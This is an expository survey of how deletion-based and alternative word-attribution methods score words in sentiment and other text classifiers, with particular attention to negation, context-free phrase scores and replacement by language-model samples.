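Deleting both "not"s raises the probability from 0.65 to 0.90, so together they make the review less favorable. But the first "not" scores +0.55 and the second +0.53, which, taken alone, would suggest the opposite. Each "not" lowers the probability by about 0.8 when it is the only one, but both scores also include the full +1.33 interaction between them. All four texts are well formed, so this is a limit of deleting one word at a time, whatever the quality of the classifier.

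Deletion scores are also hard to interpret because of scope, the part of the sentence that a negation applies to. In "the film is not only good but funny", "not" does not negate "good". Deleting it leaves "the film is only good but funny", where "only good" sounds like faint praise. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.80, "not" scores +0.15, which reflects the loss of the phrase "not only". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that understanding a negated sentence requires at least recognizing the negation and working out its scope. A single deletion score cannot separate these two steps.

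Deleting pairs of words can help. For words i and j in a text x, the quantity

f(x) − f(x without i) − f(x without j) + f(x without both)

is the sum of all the interactions that include both words. In "the plot is not clever but the cast is good", a classifier with the right scope should produce a large value for "not" and "clever" and a small one for "not" and "good", preferably measured in log-odds to keep the S-shaped curve out of it. Once all the single deletions are done, testing "not" against every other word of a twenty-word sentence takes only 19 more runs. Some of those runs will use badly broken texts ("the plot is but the cast is good"), so the skeptic's doubt about "the film is not" applies to them too.

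Many negations can't be removed by deleting one word and leaving the rest of the sentence intact. Deleting "lacks" from "the film lacks charm" leaves "the film charm", which is ungrammatical and has no clear meaning, let alone the opposite of the original. Deleting "unfunny" from "the film is unfunny" removes "funny" along with its negation, so word-level scores can't show how "un-" changes the meaning of "funny".

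The score for "isn't" depends on how the software splits the word. If it splits it into "is" and "n't", deleting "n't" from "the film isn't bad" leaves "the film is bad", the same result as deleting "not" from "the film is not bad". Deleting all of "isn't" also removes the verb and leaves "the film bad". Some models split the word into "isn", an apostrophe and "t". If these pieces score +0.60, +0.10 and +0.05, a library that averages them, as Interpreto does by default, will report +0.25 for the word, less than half the score of "isn" alone.

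These cases are not rare. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) lists 214 English negation cues: 167 words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "careless", 36 other single words, and 11 phrases, such as "no longer". "Not" makes up 42% of the single-word cues in the paper's training sentences from Wikipedia, so deletion does handle the most frequent case. But a good result for "not" may not carry over to the other forms. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether a negation was written as a prefix or as "not", even though the meaning was identical.

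### How current language models handle "not"

A deletion score can only reflect how a model handles negation, and current language models still handle it unreliably. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" It counted only the pairs in which the model answered the original question correctly. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer 48% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 60% of the time. Few people would ask such questions, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a classifier misreads a negated review.

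Size seems to help. The three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, changed their answers 39%, 47% and 63% of the time. In 2023, however, Truong and colleagues found that larger models were no better at noticing negation, and sometimes worse, unless they had been through instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. All the Gemma models in the 2026 comparison had that training.

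"Not" can shift a model's output in the right direction even when the model's answer is wrong. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt without "not". The models gave the right answer the higher probability in 92% to 97% of the prompts without negation, but in only 45% to 58% of those with it. Yet in 95% to 98% of the pairs, the negation shifted the balance between the two candidate answers in the right direction. The direction of this shift is essentially the sign of a deletion score for "not", measured in log-odds. "Not" would therefore get a score with the correct sign almost every time, even though the models got about half of the negated prompts wrong. Checking whether a model handles negation requires looking at its prediction as well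 as the score.

Zhou and colleagues also looked inside two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, first carries information about "not" to the position of the word it negates. Middle layers then pass a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt. For "not gas", this representation favors "solid". Zhou and colleagues found signs that the models built such a representation in more than 80% of the examples, and signs that they directly suppressed the negated idea in more than 30%. Some later attention components counteract the negation by promoting words that usually go with the negated idea, so a model can complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Disabling attention in the later layers raised accuracy on negated prompts from 51% to 68% for Llama and from 45% to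 66% for Mistral.

The constructed meaning is consistent with the identity. Neither "not" nor "gas" suggests "solid" alone, so the effect has to come from an interaction. Yoon and colleagues report results less favorable to the models. In their experiments, the models weakened the original answer and promoted a default answer from the same category, such as "Paris" among capitals, largely regardless of which answer the question had excluded. They repeated the excluded answer especially often when it was also the default. The difference between the studies may be partly due to their tasks. "Not a gas" leaves few alternatives, while any of hundreds of cities would be a correct answer to "not the capital of Spain". A two-class sentiment classifier is closer to the first case, though neither study tested one.

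The failures that Yoon and colleagues examined came from negation that was present but too weak. In one attention component of Gemma 3 12B, attention to the words that point to the original answer fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. The more confident models had been in an answer, the more often they repeated it. Training that required larger corrections for more confident answers raised the rate of changed answers from 47% to 85% on five benchmarks not used in training. Tan and Blanco got smaller gains by training BERT to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation. Its accuracy on questions about negated passages rose from 46.8% to 50.1% when the negations in training were prefixes and suffixes, and to 48.3% when they were single words such as "not".

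If sentiment classifiers share the weakness that Yoon and colleagues describe, "not" will most often fail to flip the verdict when it negates the strongest words. Suppose a classifier gives "the film is brilliant" log-odds of 6 for "positive", and adding "not" lowers them only to 2. The classifier still labels "the film is not brilliant" positive, with a probability of 0.88. "Not" scores −4 in log-odds, a large effect in the right direction, but only −0.12 in probability.

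## The case for scoring words and phrases apart from their context

The deletion score for "favorite" in "used to be my favorite" combines the word's own praise with the reversal caused by "used to be". Murdoch and colleagues argue that the main reason to use an LSTM is that it captures such combinations, so an explanation should show the parts and the combination separately.

In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) make the same complaint, using the example "not interesting". Deleting "interesting" makes the text less negative, so the word gets a negative score. They want one score for each word and another for the phrase. The difference between the phrase's score and the sum of the word scores then measures the effect of combining the words. This subtraction makes sense only if neither word's score already includes the other's influence.

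On this view, a good explanation of "the film is not bad" would show −0.10 for "not", −0.45 for "bad" and +0.30 for "not bad", instead of the two positive deletion scores.

### Contextual decomposition step by step

Murdoch and colleagues designed contextual decomposition for LSTMs, which keep two lists of numbers as they process text, a memory and an output state. To score "favorite" without deleting any words, the method splits both lists after every word into two parts, β and γ, that add up to the original. β comes from "favorite" alone, and γ comes from everything else, including any joint effect of "favorite" and other words.

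Until the network reaches "favorite", β is zero. The network then updates its memory by the rule

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate.

The candidate is the new information. The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory to keep and how much of the candidate to add. The gates and the candidate each depend on the current word, the previous output state and a constant called the bias.

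Suppose one unit of the network has an input gate of 0.5, the sum of +0.4 from "favorite", −0.4 from the earlier words and +0.5 from the bias. Its candidate is −0.2, the sum of +0.6 from "favorite" and −0.8 from the earlier words. Multiplying the gate by the candidate term by term gives six products.

| Part of the input gate | Part of the candidate | Product | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| favorite, +0.4 | favorite, +0.6 | +0.24 | β |
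| bias, +0.5 | favorite, +0.6 | +0.30 | β |
| earlier words, −0.4 | favorite, +0.6 | −0.24 | γ |
| favorite, +0.4 | earlier words, −0.8 | −0.32 | γ |
| bias, +0.5 | earlier words, −0.8 | −0.40 | γ |
| earlier words, −0.4 | earlier words, −0.8 | +0.32 | γ |

β receives +0.54 and γ receives −0.64, which add up to the true value of −0.10. A product goes to β only if no other word had a part in it. Deleting "favorite" would instead remove all four products that involve the word. If the other contributions stayed the same, the deletion score in this unit would be −0.02. The same calculation therefore makes "favorite" clearly positive by one method and slightly negative by the other.

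The method divides the product of the forget gate and the old memory in the same way, then carries β and γ through the remaining words. If a later word makes the network forget "favorite", the loss counts towards γ. At the end of the text, the network multiplies its output state by weights to get a raw score for each class. The output state is the sum of β and γ, so each raw score has two parts. The part from β is the phrase's score for that class. With two classes, the difference between the phrase's two scores is in log-odds.

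One complication is that a gate is not a plain sum. The network adds up the contributions and passes the total through an S-shaped curve, so the method needs a rule for dividing the result. Murdoch and colleagues average over every order in which one could add the contributions, much as Shapley values do. For two contributions a and b and the curve tanh, which runs from −1 to 1, the share of a is

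½[tanh(a) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(a + b) − tanh(b)].

The shares always add up to the true output, but the rule for dividing it is a choice. Murdoch and colleagues always add the bias first because this improved the results, and they leave the output gate whole because splitting it did not improve them.

### Tests on SST and Yelp

There is no ground truth for an LSTM's word scores, so Murdoch and colleagues used the weights of a logistic regression as a substitute and measured how well each method's scores correlated with them. Their LSTM was 87.2% accurate on SST-2 and 95.4% accurate on Yelp reviews.

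| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times word vector | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Deletion | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.52 |

Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, comes close to contextual decomposition on SST. On Yelp, the best method is cell decomposition, an earlier technique by Murdoch and Arthur Szlam.

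Deletion may have done badly partly because of the scale it uses. Murdoch and colleagues describe it as measuring the change in log-probability, whereas a logistic regression weight is a fixed amount of log-odds. If deleting a word lowers the log-odds by 3, the log-probability falls by 0.05 when the log-odds start at 6, but by 1.81 when they start at 1. A word's score therefore depends heavily on how confident the network was, which would weaken the correlation with the regression weights even in a perfectly additive classifier.

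Arras and colleagues object more broadly that logistic regression on single words is an inadequate standard because it ignores order and context, which an LSTM can use. They also doubt comparisons with human ratings of phrases, since those ratings ignore the rest of the sentence. A method that aims to remove context will match a model that has none, so the correlations show that contextual decomposition comes close to its aim, but they are weak evidence of faithfulness.

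Murdoch and colleagues then searched Yelp reviews for phrases of up to five words, such as "used to be my favorite", that contained a shorter phrase with strong sentiment of the opposite kind. The other methods gave positive and negative subphrases nearly the same range of scores, while contextual decomposition separated them clearly.

Murdoch and colleagues ran a similar test on SST reviews in which a passage making up one-third to two-thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. In one, the reviewer finds it easy to love an actress but harder and harder to understand her choices. They measured how well each method's scores separated positive from negative passages, from 0 for no separation in the right direction to 1 for complete separation. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradients 0.61, deletion 0.58, integrated gradients 0.33 and cell decomposition 0. Integrated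 gradients, the runner-up on single SST words, rated 87% of the positive passages as negative. Deletion did much better on these long passages than its results on short phrases would suggest.

Murdoch and colleagues tested negation on SST phrases of fewer than ten words, such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". They measured the interaction by subtracting the scores of the negation and of the part it negates from the score of the whole phrase. Contextual decomposition clearly separated negations that made a phrase positive from those that made it negative, while with deletion the two groups overlapped around zero. They plotted the result but gave no number for the overlap.

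The subtraction has a different meaning for deletion scores. For "the film is not bad", it gives +0.85 using the contributions of the words alone, but −0.85 using deletion scores, because deletion scores count the interaction twice. Only the sign changes, so this alone cannot explain why the two groups overlapped.

### Sampling the surrounding words

A follow-up, *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018), extended contextual decomposition to other kinds of network and used it to build a tree of phrases. The procedure starts from single words and repeatedly joins neighboring groups that interact strongly, scoring each new group.

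Jin and colleagues found that the scores still depend on context, because the formula for dividing the curve's output includes b, the contribution of the other words. If "favorite" contributes 1, its share is 0.76 when the other words contribute nothing but 0.40 when they contribute −3. Leaving the output gate undivided makes the scores depend further on context, because the other words help set that gate, which scales β.

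A simpler way to remove context is to run the classifier on the phrase alone. To score "very bad" in "not very bad", Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, replace "not" with a placeholder, run the classifier, and subtract its output on a text made up entirely of placeholders. They call the result an "island effect". After they group all the words that interact, the group scores add up to the total change in the output. They note that this is not true of contextual decomposition or of the sampling methods described below.

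Running a classifier on isolated phrases can produce misleading scores. Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on SST-2 sentences plus single words with the wrong labels. It was as accurate on sentences as the original LSTM. But when they scored words by running the network on each one by itself, the scores had a correlation of −0.38 with logistic regression weights, compared with 0.68 for the original. The network had learned to treat isolated words differently, so the scores described only how it handled words on their own. Few developers would train a classifier this way, but one that has never seen isolated words could also treat them oddly. Placeholders carry a similar risk unless the classifier was trained with them.

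Jin and colleagues therefore surround the phrase with other plausible words. A language model trained on the same reviews replaces up to ten words around the phrase. For each new context, the classifier runs once with the phrase and once with padding tokens in its place. The phrase's score is

the average over sampled contexts of [output with the phrase − output with padding].

Jin and colleagues call this method sampling and occlusion. It averages an ordinary deletion score over many possible surroundings. They also use sampling inside contextual decomposition, averaging over the values that each activation function receives in different contexts. With 20 samples, sampling and occlusion takes 40 model runs per phrase. A twenty-word sentence has 39 words and phrases if every phrase splits in two, so explaining all of them takes 1,560 runs, compared with 21 to delete each word once.

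Jin and colleagues compared word scores with logistic regression weights, and phrase scores with the human ratings in SST. The correlations on SST-2 were as follows.

| Method | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases | BERT, words | BERT, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Phrase fed alone | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
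| Contextual decomposition with sampling | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Sampling helps a lot with BERT and less with the LSTM. Contextual decomposition does no better than deletion on the LSTM, which contradicts the large gap Murdoch and colleagues found. Jin and colleagues measured deletion in raw class scores, so the change of scale may explain part of the difference. They also trained their LSTM only on whole sentences, and it was less accurate (82%).

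On the LSTM, much of a method's success on the word test may come from averaging. When Jin and colleagues averaged each word's plain deletion scores over the SST-2 test set, the correlation rose to 0.715, almost as high as with sampling and occlusion. With BERT it reached only 0.29, so averaging over the test set can't replace sampling for that model.

### The opposite complaint

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, criticize deletion for nearly the opposite reason. They argue that it scores words by their inherent sentiment rather than their meaning in context. In "talented and terribly charismatic", "terribly" strengthens the praise but gets a negative score. They attribute this to the classifier's probability, which can be very high even for meaningless text and so may not indicate whether the evidence is present.

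Their alternative replaces the probability with agreement among similar training examples:

1. After training, run every training text through the network and store its internal representation at each layer, along with the network's prediction for it.
2. For a new text, find the 75 stored examples with the most similar representations at each layer, and predict a class from them.
3. Calculate the share of these neighbors that belong to the predicted class. Wallace and colleagues call this share "conformity".
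4. Delete a word, repeat the search, and score the word by how much conformity falls.

The nearest-neighbor classifier was as accurate on SST as the original LSTM (86.6% against 86.7%). It highlighted fewer words than ordinary deletion, 3.65 against 5.79 in test sentences averaging 20 words. However, it can fail to highlight anything when a text makes the same point several times.

To test how each method scores "terribly", Wallace and colleagues took positive sentences containing "great", replaced it with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and put "terribly" in front. They then ranked the words in each of the 66 resulting sentences from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.68 under deletion and 1.1 under gradients, so both methods usually placed it at or near the negative end. Under conformity, its average rank was 7.9.

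The ranks may exaggerate the difference. Some word has to be the most negative, even in a glowing review, and Wallace and colleagues say that deleting words like "terribly" changes the probability only slightly. A rank of 7.9 also doesn't show that the method identified "terribly" as praise. In their original example, conformity gives the word no importance.

The deletion score is also probably not a mistake. Removing "terribly" from "a terribly wonderful film" leaves a fluent sentence, so a negative score means that the network rates "a wonderful film" as more positive. A person would probably disagree, but that would be a fault in the network, which deletion correctly exposes. Conformity describes a different classifier, whose predictions are based on neighbors' labels, and equal accuracy does not mean that the two classifiers respond to words in the same way.

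Both complaints can still be right about the sentences they describe, because either a word's own contribution or its interactions can dominate its deletion score. If "favorite" contributes +3 in log-odds and its interactions with "used to be" contribute −4, its score is −1, and the negative sign comes from the context. If "terribly" contributes −1 and its interaction with "charismatic" contributes only +0.3, its score is −0.7, which mostly reflects the word itself.

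The two groups, however, want opposite corrections. If "favorite" should keep its own value whatever surrounds it, then "terribly" should stay negative, which is what Wallace and colleagues object to. A single number per word cannot satisfy both groups, but separate scores for words and phrases could. If "charismatic" scored +2 and "terribly charismatic" scored +1.3, a reader could see that the network responds to both words but fails to treat "terribly" as an intensifier. Wallace and colleagues did not include contextual decomposition in their comparison, so it remains untested whether the method would show this on the "terribly" sentences.

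### Decomposition where the answer is known

Contextual decomposition also did poorly on part of the arithmetic task from Arras and colleagues, on which zeroing inputs failed. On addition, its scores matched the two marked numbers almost perfectly. On subtraction, its scores should have had a correlation of +1 with the first number and −1 with the second, but the correlations averaged −0.26 and −0.50 over 50 networks. Only 49% of the total score fell on the marked numbers. Zeroing inputs gave better correlations but put a smaller share of the score on those numbers.

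This failure is a problem for contextual decomposition because the method is supposed to untangle what a network's gates do, and subtraction depends on them. A network can add two numbers without regard to their order, but to subtract them it has to use its gates to keep track of which came first. Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates were close to their limits, where the method's rule for dividing the S-shaped curve becomes inaccurate. If so, the method could also fail on real networks whose gates are close to their limits, although the networks in this test had only one memory unit each.

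Two other methods passed. One multiplies each input by its gradient. The other, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's score among the units that fed into it. When a gate multiplies a signal, the version that passed gives the signal the whole score and the gate none. On subtraction, its correlations were 0.99 and −0.99.

In the SST test where probability-based deletion scores count as 100, contextual decomposition scored 92 for words that supported the right answer and 36 for words that worked against it. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 97 and 49, close to deletion with raw scores. The test favors deletion, so 92 is a respectable result. A software bug is unlikely to explain the 36, since Arras and colleagues had changed a line of the released code, which consistently improved the method's results.

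They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to study negation. They combined negations with words that the network classified as positive, to make phrases like "not good", and kept 213 that the network classified as negative. On average, the negation contributed +2.5 towards "negative" and the positive word contributed −1.4. In 1,745 phrases like "not very good", the negation contributed +2.74, the intensifier −0.34 and the positive word −2.00. The method still scores the positive word as positive and attributes the reversal to the negation, much as Murdoch and colleagues would want.

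Deletion would probably give the positive word the opposite sign. Arras and colleagues used only negations that the network classified as neutral by themselves. Deleting the positive word from one of these phrases therefore changes the classification from negative to neutral, so the word probably helped make the phrase negative. Both descriptions fit the same network, but they differ because one method divides up a score and the other measures the effect of removing a word.

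The averages cover only cases where the network handled negation correctly. It classified 26% of the initial set of "not good" phrases as neutral and 14% as positive. The five negations left after selection were "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor", so the results do not cover "not". Arras and colleagues also tried phrases of the "not bad" type, but the network classified 99% of them as negative or very negative. They left these out, so the comparison of methods lacks its most interesting case.

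### The reply from supporters of deletion

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets the standard that an explanation of a prediction should reflect how the model reached it. Supporters of deletion can argue that context-free scores fail this standard. When the network read "used to be my favorite", it processed "favorite" only together with the words before it, so a score for "favorite" in other surroundings describes something the classifier did not compute on this input.

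Jin and colleagues largely concede the point. They write that context independence makes theirs a "global" explanation, meaning it describes a model's average behavior. They respond that a tree of such scores can still explain a single prediction, and report that people trusted BERT more when shown these trees than when shown explanations from two older methods. But greater trust doesn't show that the explanations are faithful to the model. A user who asks why a particular review got 0.1 learns from a sampled score that "favorite" usually makes predictions more positive, which is useful background but doesn't explain that review's result.

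The objection is weaker against contextual decomposition, because β and γ are parts of numbers the network computed. The method's weakness is that the split depends on conventions. A different rule for the bias or the order of addition would give "favorite" a different score, and running the classifier could not show which score was right. Anyone can check a deletion score, however, by running the classifier on the shortened text.

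Deletion can also be used to score phrases. *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds a tree from deletion scores alone. The method measures how much the score of one group of words changes when another group is absent, joins the two groups that affect each other most, and repeats. The groups need not be adjacent, so "courage" can join "is inspiring" from another part of the sentence.

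They tested the method on BERT and SST-2 by deleting the top 20% of words and measuring how far the predicted class's probability fell. It fell by 39.0 percentage points with the tree version of contextual decomposition, 42.0 with plain deletion and 56.3 with grouped deletion. Ju and colleagues warn that this measure favors methods based on erasing words, so plain deletion's small lead over contextual decomposition means little. The gap between plain and grouped deletion is more informative because both methods erase words. It suggests that a good part of the benefit of scoring phrases comes from grouping the right words, and that phrases can be scored in context.

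## The case for replacing words instead of deleting them

A deletion score depends on the classifier's output for a text with a word missing. If that text is out-of-distribution (unlike anything in the training data), the change in output reflects both the loss of the word and the classifier's reaction to broken text. Some researchers therefore replace the word with other words, so that the classifier only runs on complete sentences.

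*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) illustrates the problem using a classifier that labels every ungrammatical text negative. Suppose it gives "it's a masterpiece" a 0.95 probability of being positive and any ungrammatical text 0.05. Deleting "a" leaves "it's masterpiece", so "a" scores +0.90, the same as "masterpiece". "It's a disaster" already gets 0.05, so no deletion changes the probability, and "disaster" scores zero. The scores reflect only the classifier's response to bad grammar.

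Real classifiers are less extreme, but a small change can still affect their output more than it should. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) shows a classifier that gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability to 0.890, a drop of 1.75 in log-odds, which is large for a change to one comma. The example uses a placeholder, though, and deleting the comma would have left a nearly normal sentence.

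### Two questions behind one score

People who argue about deletion are often asking different questions. Some want to know what the classifier outputs for the exact string that remains, which in the earlier example is 0.40 for "the film is not". Others want to know how much the information in "bad" contributed to the prediction. That depends on what the classifier would output if only the last word were unknown, and no string expresses this. Harbecke and Alt argue formally that because a classifier takes complete inputs, f(x without word i) has no exact definition and every method has to approximate it.

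The same dispute exists over Shapley values, which also require a way to handle left-out inputs. An "interventional" expectation fills a missing input with values drawn without regard to the other inputs. An "observational" one uses values that tend to occur alongside them. In "the film is not ___", the interventional approach would fill the blank with "of" and "Tuesday" as well as "good", while the observational approach would mostly use adjectives. Earlier papers had argued that one approach was better in general. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the application, and on whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the data.

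Plain deletion is closer to the "true to the model" side because it removes one word, keeps the rest, and accepts whatever strange text results. That suits a developer who wants to know how a classifier will handle notes with missing words. A reader who asks why a finished review scored 0.80 probably wants to know how the information in the review affected the score, and the classifier's reaction to broken text doesn't help explain that.

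### How models behave on reduced text

The best-known evidence that models behave oddly on incomplete text comes from Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly removed the least important word from an input, recalculating the importance of the remaining words each time, for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They explored several removal orders at once to find the shortest possible inputs.

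They used three tasks: answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), answering questions about a picture (VQA), and deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither (SNLI). They shortened only the question or the hypothesis. Crowd workers then tried each task on 200 examples that the model had got right.

| Task | Average words left | People's accuracy, full input | People's accuracy, reduced input |
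|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, hypothesis follows | 1.50 | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neither | 1.50 | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 1.50 | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The SQuAD accuracies are F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers, and 1.50 is the average for SNLI as a whole. The models gave the same answers, usually with similar confidence. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model's confidence in the right answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

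These inputs had lost nearly all their words, which is a much harsher change than deleting one. Feng and colleagues also report similar results on sentiment analysis, but they give no figures. The first step in one of their SQuAD examples is more relevant to deletion scores, because it deletes only the word "Broncos". The passage gives the practice grounds of two football teams, and the question is where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl. Without "Broncos", nobody could tell which team the question is about, yet the model still picks the right answer with about 90% confidence.

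"Broncos" therefore gets a deletion score near zero. Feng and colleagues say the score is low because the model doesn't need the team's name, not because the method is flawed. They may be right, but the model may instead use the name when it is there and guess confidently when it isn't. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would help settle this. If the answer changed to the Panthers' practice ground, the model did use the name, and the deletion score missed it.

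The broken text that deletion leaves behind can distort scores in either direction. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, which would make unimportant words look important. Feng and colleagues found models that stayed confident on nonsense, which would make important words look unimportant. A user therefore can't correct deletion scores by assuming they are always too high or always too low.

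Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) provide a cleaner test in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They trained ten BERT models and ten RoBERTa models (RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT) on each of SST-2 and SNLI, then randomly chose 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and removed the same ones in different ways. On SST-2, replacing tokens with zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than replacing them with BERT's mask token. Cutting tokens out lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than leaving them in place and blocking attention to them. Because the lost information was the same in each comparison, the gaps must come from how the models react to the form of the reduced text.

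### Why an unambiguous output can still mislead

Supporters of deletion can reply that a strange reaction is still the model's own. Hase and colleagues concede this. They write that, for a single trained model, there is no ambiguity that its confidence drops because someone replaced part of the input. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar would be asking about a different model with different training data.

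Hase and colleagues object that explanations made by deleting words can be "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. But on an input unlike the training data, the model's output also depends on the random numbers that training started from and on settings that nobody chose with such inputs in mind.

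Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. If the mask token replaces a deleted word, the word's score is the model's output on the word minus its output on the mask token, which never appeared in training. Suppose two training runs produce models that agree on every word in the dictionary. Both give "decent" a probability of 0.6, but one gives the mask token 0.3 and the other gives it 0.7. "Decent" then scores +0.30 with the first model and −0.10 with the second.

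How much this matters for plain deletion depends on how unfamiliar the shortened text is. The mask token is an extreme case, whereas a film review missing one word still has familiar words in a mostly familiar order. When Feng and colleagues gave one network's reduced SNLI inputs to a network with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, which suggests that outputs on nonsense are not purely random. Both networks had probably learned similar cues from the same data.

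### Filling the gap with likely words

Replacement avoids the broken text altogether. A masked language model gives a probability to every word that could fill a gap, and BERT's original training included exactly this task. Harbecke and Alt, and Kim and colleagues, use these probabilities to approximate the missing output:

f(x without word i) ≈ Σ p(w | the other words) × f(x with w in place of word i), summed over candidate words w.

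The language model takes the text with the word hidden and computes a probability for each candidate replacement. The classifier then runs on the text once with each candidate in the gap. The average of its outputs, weighted by those probabilities, replaces its output on the text with the word deleted. This is close to Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's original method from 2008.

Suppose that a language model allows only three words in "the film is not ___".

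| Word in the gap | Likelihood | Probability of "positive" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| bad | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| great | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.32, so "bad" scores 0.80 − 0.32 = +0.48. Plain deletion gave it +0.40, but that score depended on the classifier's output for the fragment "the film is not". The replacement score uses only normal sentences. It is still positive, so the sign wasn't an artifact of broken grammar. After "the film is not", "bad" makes the review more favorable than the usual alternatives would.

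The score now compares the original word with those alternatives, which include the word itself. Replacing "bad" with "bad" changes nothing, so that alternative adds nothing to the score. A word to which the language model assigns a probability close to 1 will therefore score close to zero, whatever its effect on the classifier.

Replacement can also change a score that was already sound. Deleting "not" from "the film is not bad" leaves a fluent sentence, and "not" scores +0.75. Suppose the language model fills "the film is ___ bad" with "very" (likelihood 0.5, output 0.03), "so" (0.3 and 0.04) and "not" (0.2 and 0.80). The weighted average output is 0.19, so the score falls to +0.61. It falls because replacement compares "not" with a mixture of intensifiers and "not" itself, rather than with its absence.

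Harbecke and Alt give an example from SST-2, "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a RoBERTa classifier correctly labels negative. They drew 100 replacements for "forced" from BERT. The sixteen most frequent account for 43 of the draws, and the classifier's average probability of "negative" for them is 0.55. That probability is about 1 with "cold" or "old", but below 0.001 with "warm", "beautiful" or "wonderful". The classifier therefore labels "beautiful, familiar and thoroughly condescending" positive with near certainty.

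Replacement gives "forced" a high score, while deletion and the other methods Harbecke and Alt tried do not. Both results can be right, because the classifier still labels the text negative without "forced" but would have labeled it positive with a word of praise in the same place. The replacements also expose a weakness in the classifier that deleting "forced" would not. However, some replacements are unnatural. The most frequent one was "familiar", which produces "familiar, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that a language model can suggest words that are ungrammatical, or that are grammatical but make no sense for the task.

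They also calculate the standard deviation of the outputs across the replacements, which measures how much the prediction depends on what is in that position, regardless of which word was there originally. In the "bad" example it is 0.31, which is large given a maximum of 0.5.

Kim and colleagues use the same average but measure the change in log-odds. They average the probabilities before converting to log-odds, which gives "bad" a score of 2.14 in natural logarithms, or 3.09 in the base 2 they use. Averaging the log-odds directly would instead give 2.42 in natural logarithms.

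Their method keeps the surrounding words and varies the word itself, unlike Jin and colleagues' sampling and occlusion. They point out that sampling and occlusion still replaces the phrase with padding, which leaves it exposed to the out-of-distribution problem.

### The cost, and the influence of the language model

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so scoring one word exactly would take that many classifier runs. Kim and colleagues keep only candidate replacements above a minimum likelihood and rescale the likelihoods to add up to one. With a minimum of 0.00001, an average of 791 candidates remain and the scores correlate with the exact ones at 0.9999. With a minimum of 0.001, an average of 33 remain and the correlation is 0.993. At that higher minimum, a twenty-word sentence would take about 660 classifier runs, compared with 21 for deletion.

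More seriously, the explanation now depends on a second model. Kim and colleagues explained the same BERT classifier with four sources of likelihoods. Treating all tokens as equally likely gave poor explanations. Using each token's overall frequency in the training data was only slightly better. This ignores the surrounding words, much as an interventional expectation does. With a standard BERT language model, the explanations highlighted important words but also gave "film" a score of 0.256 and "movie" a score of 0.631 in two positive reviews. After they trained the language model further on SST-2, those scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321.

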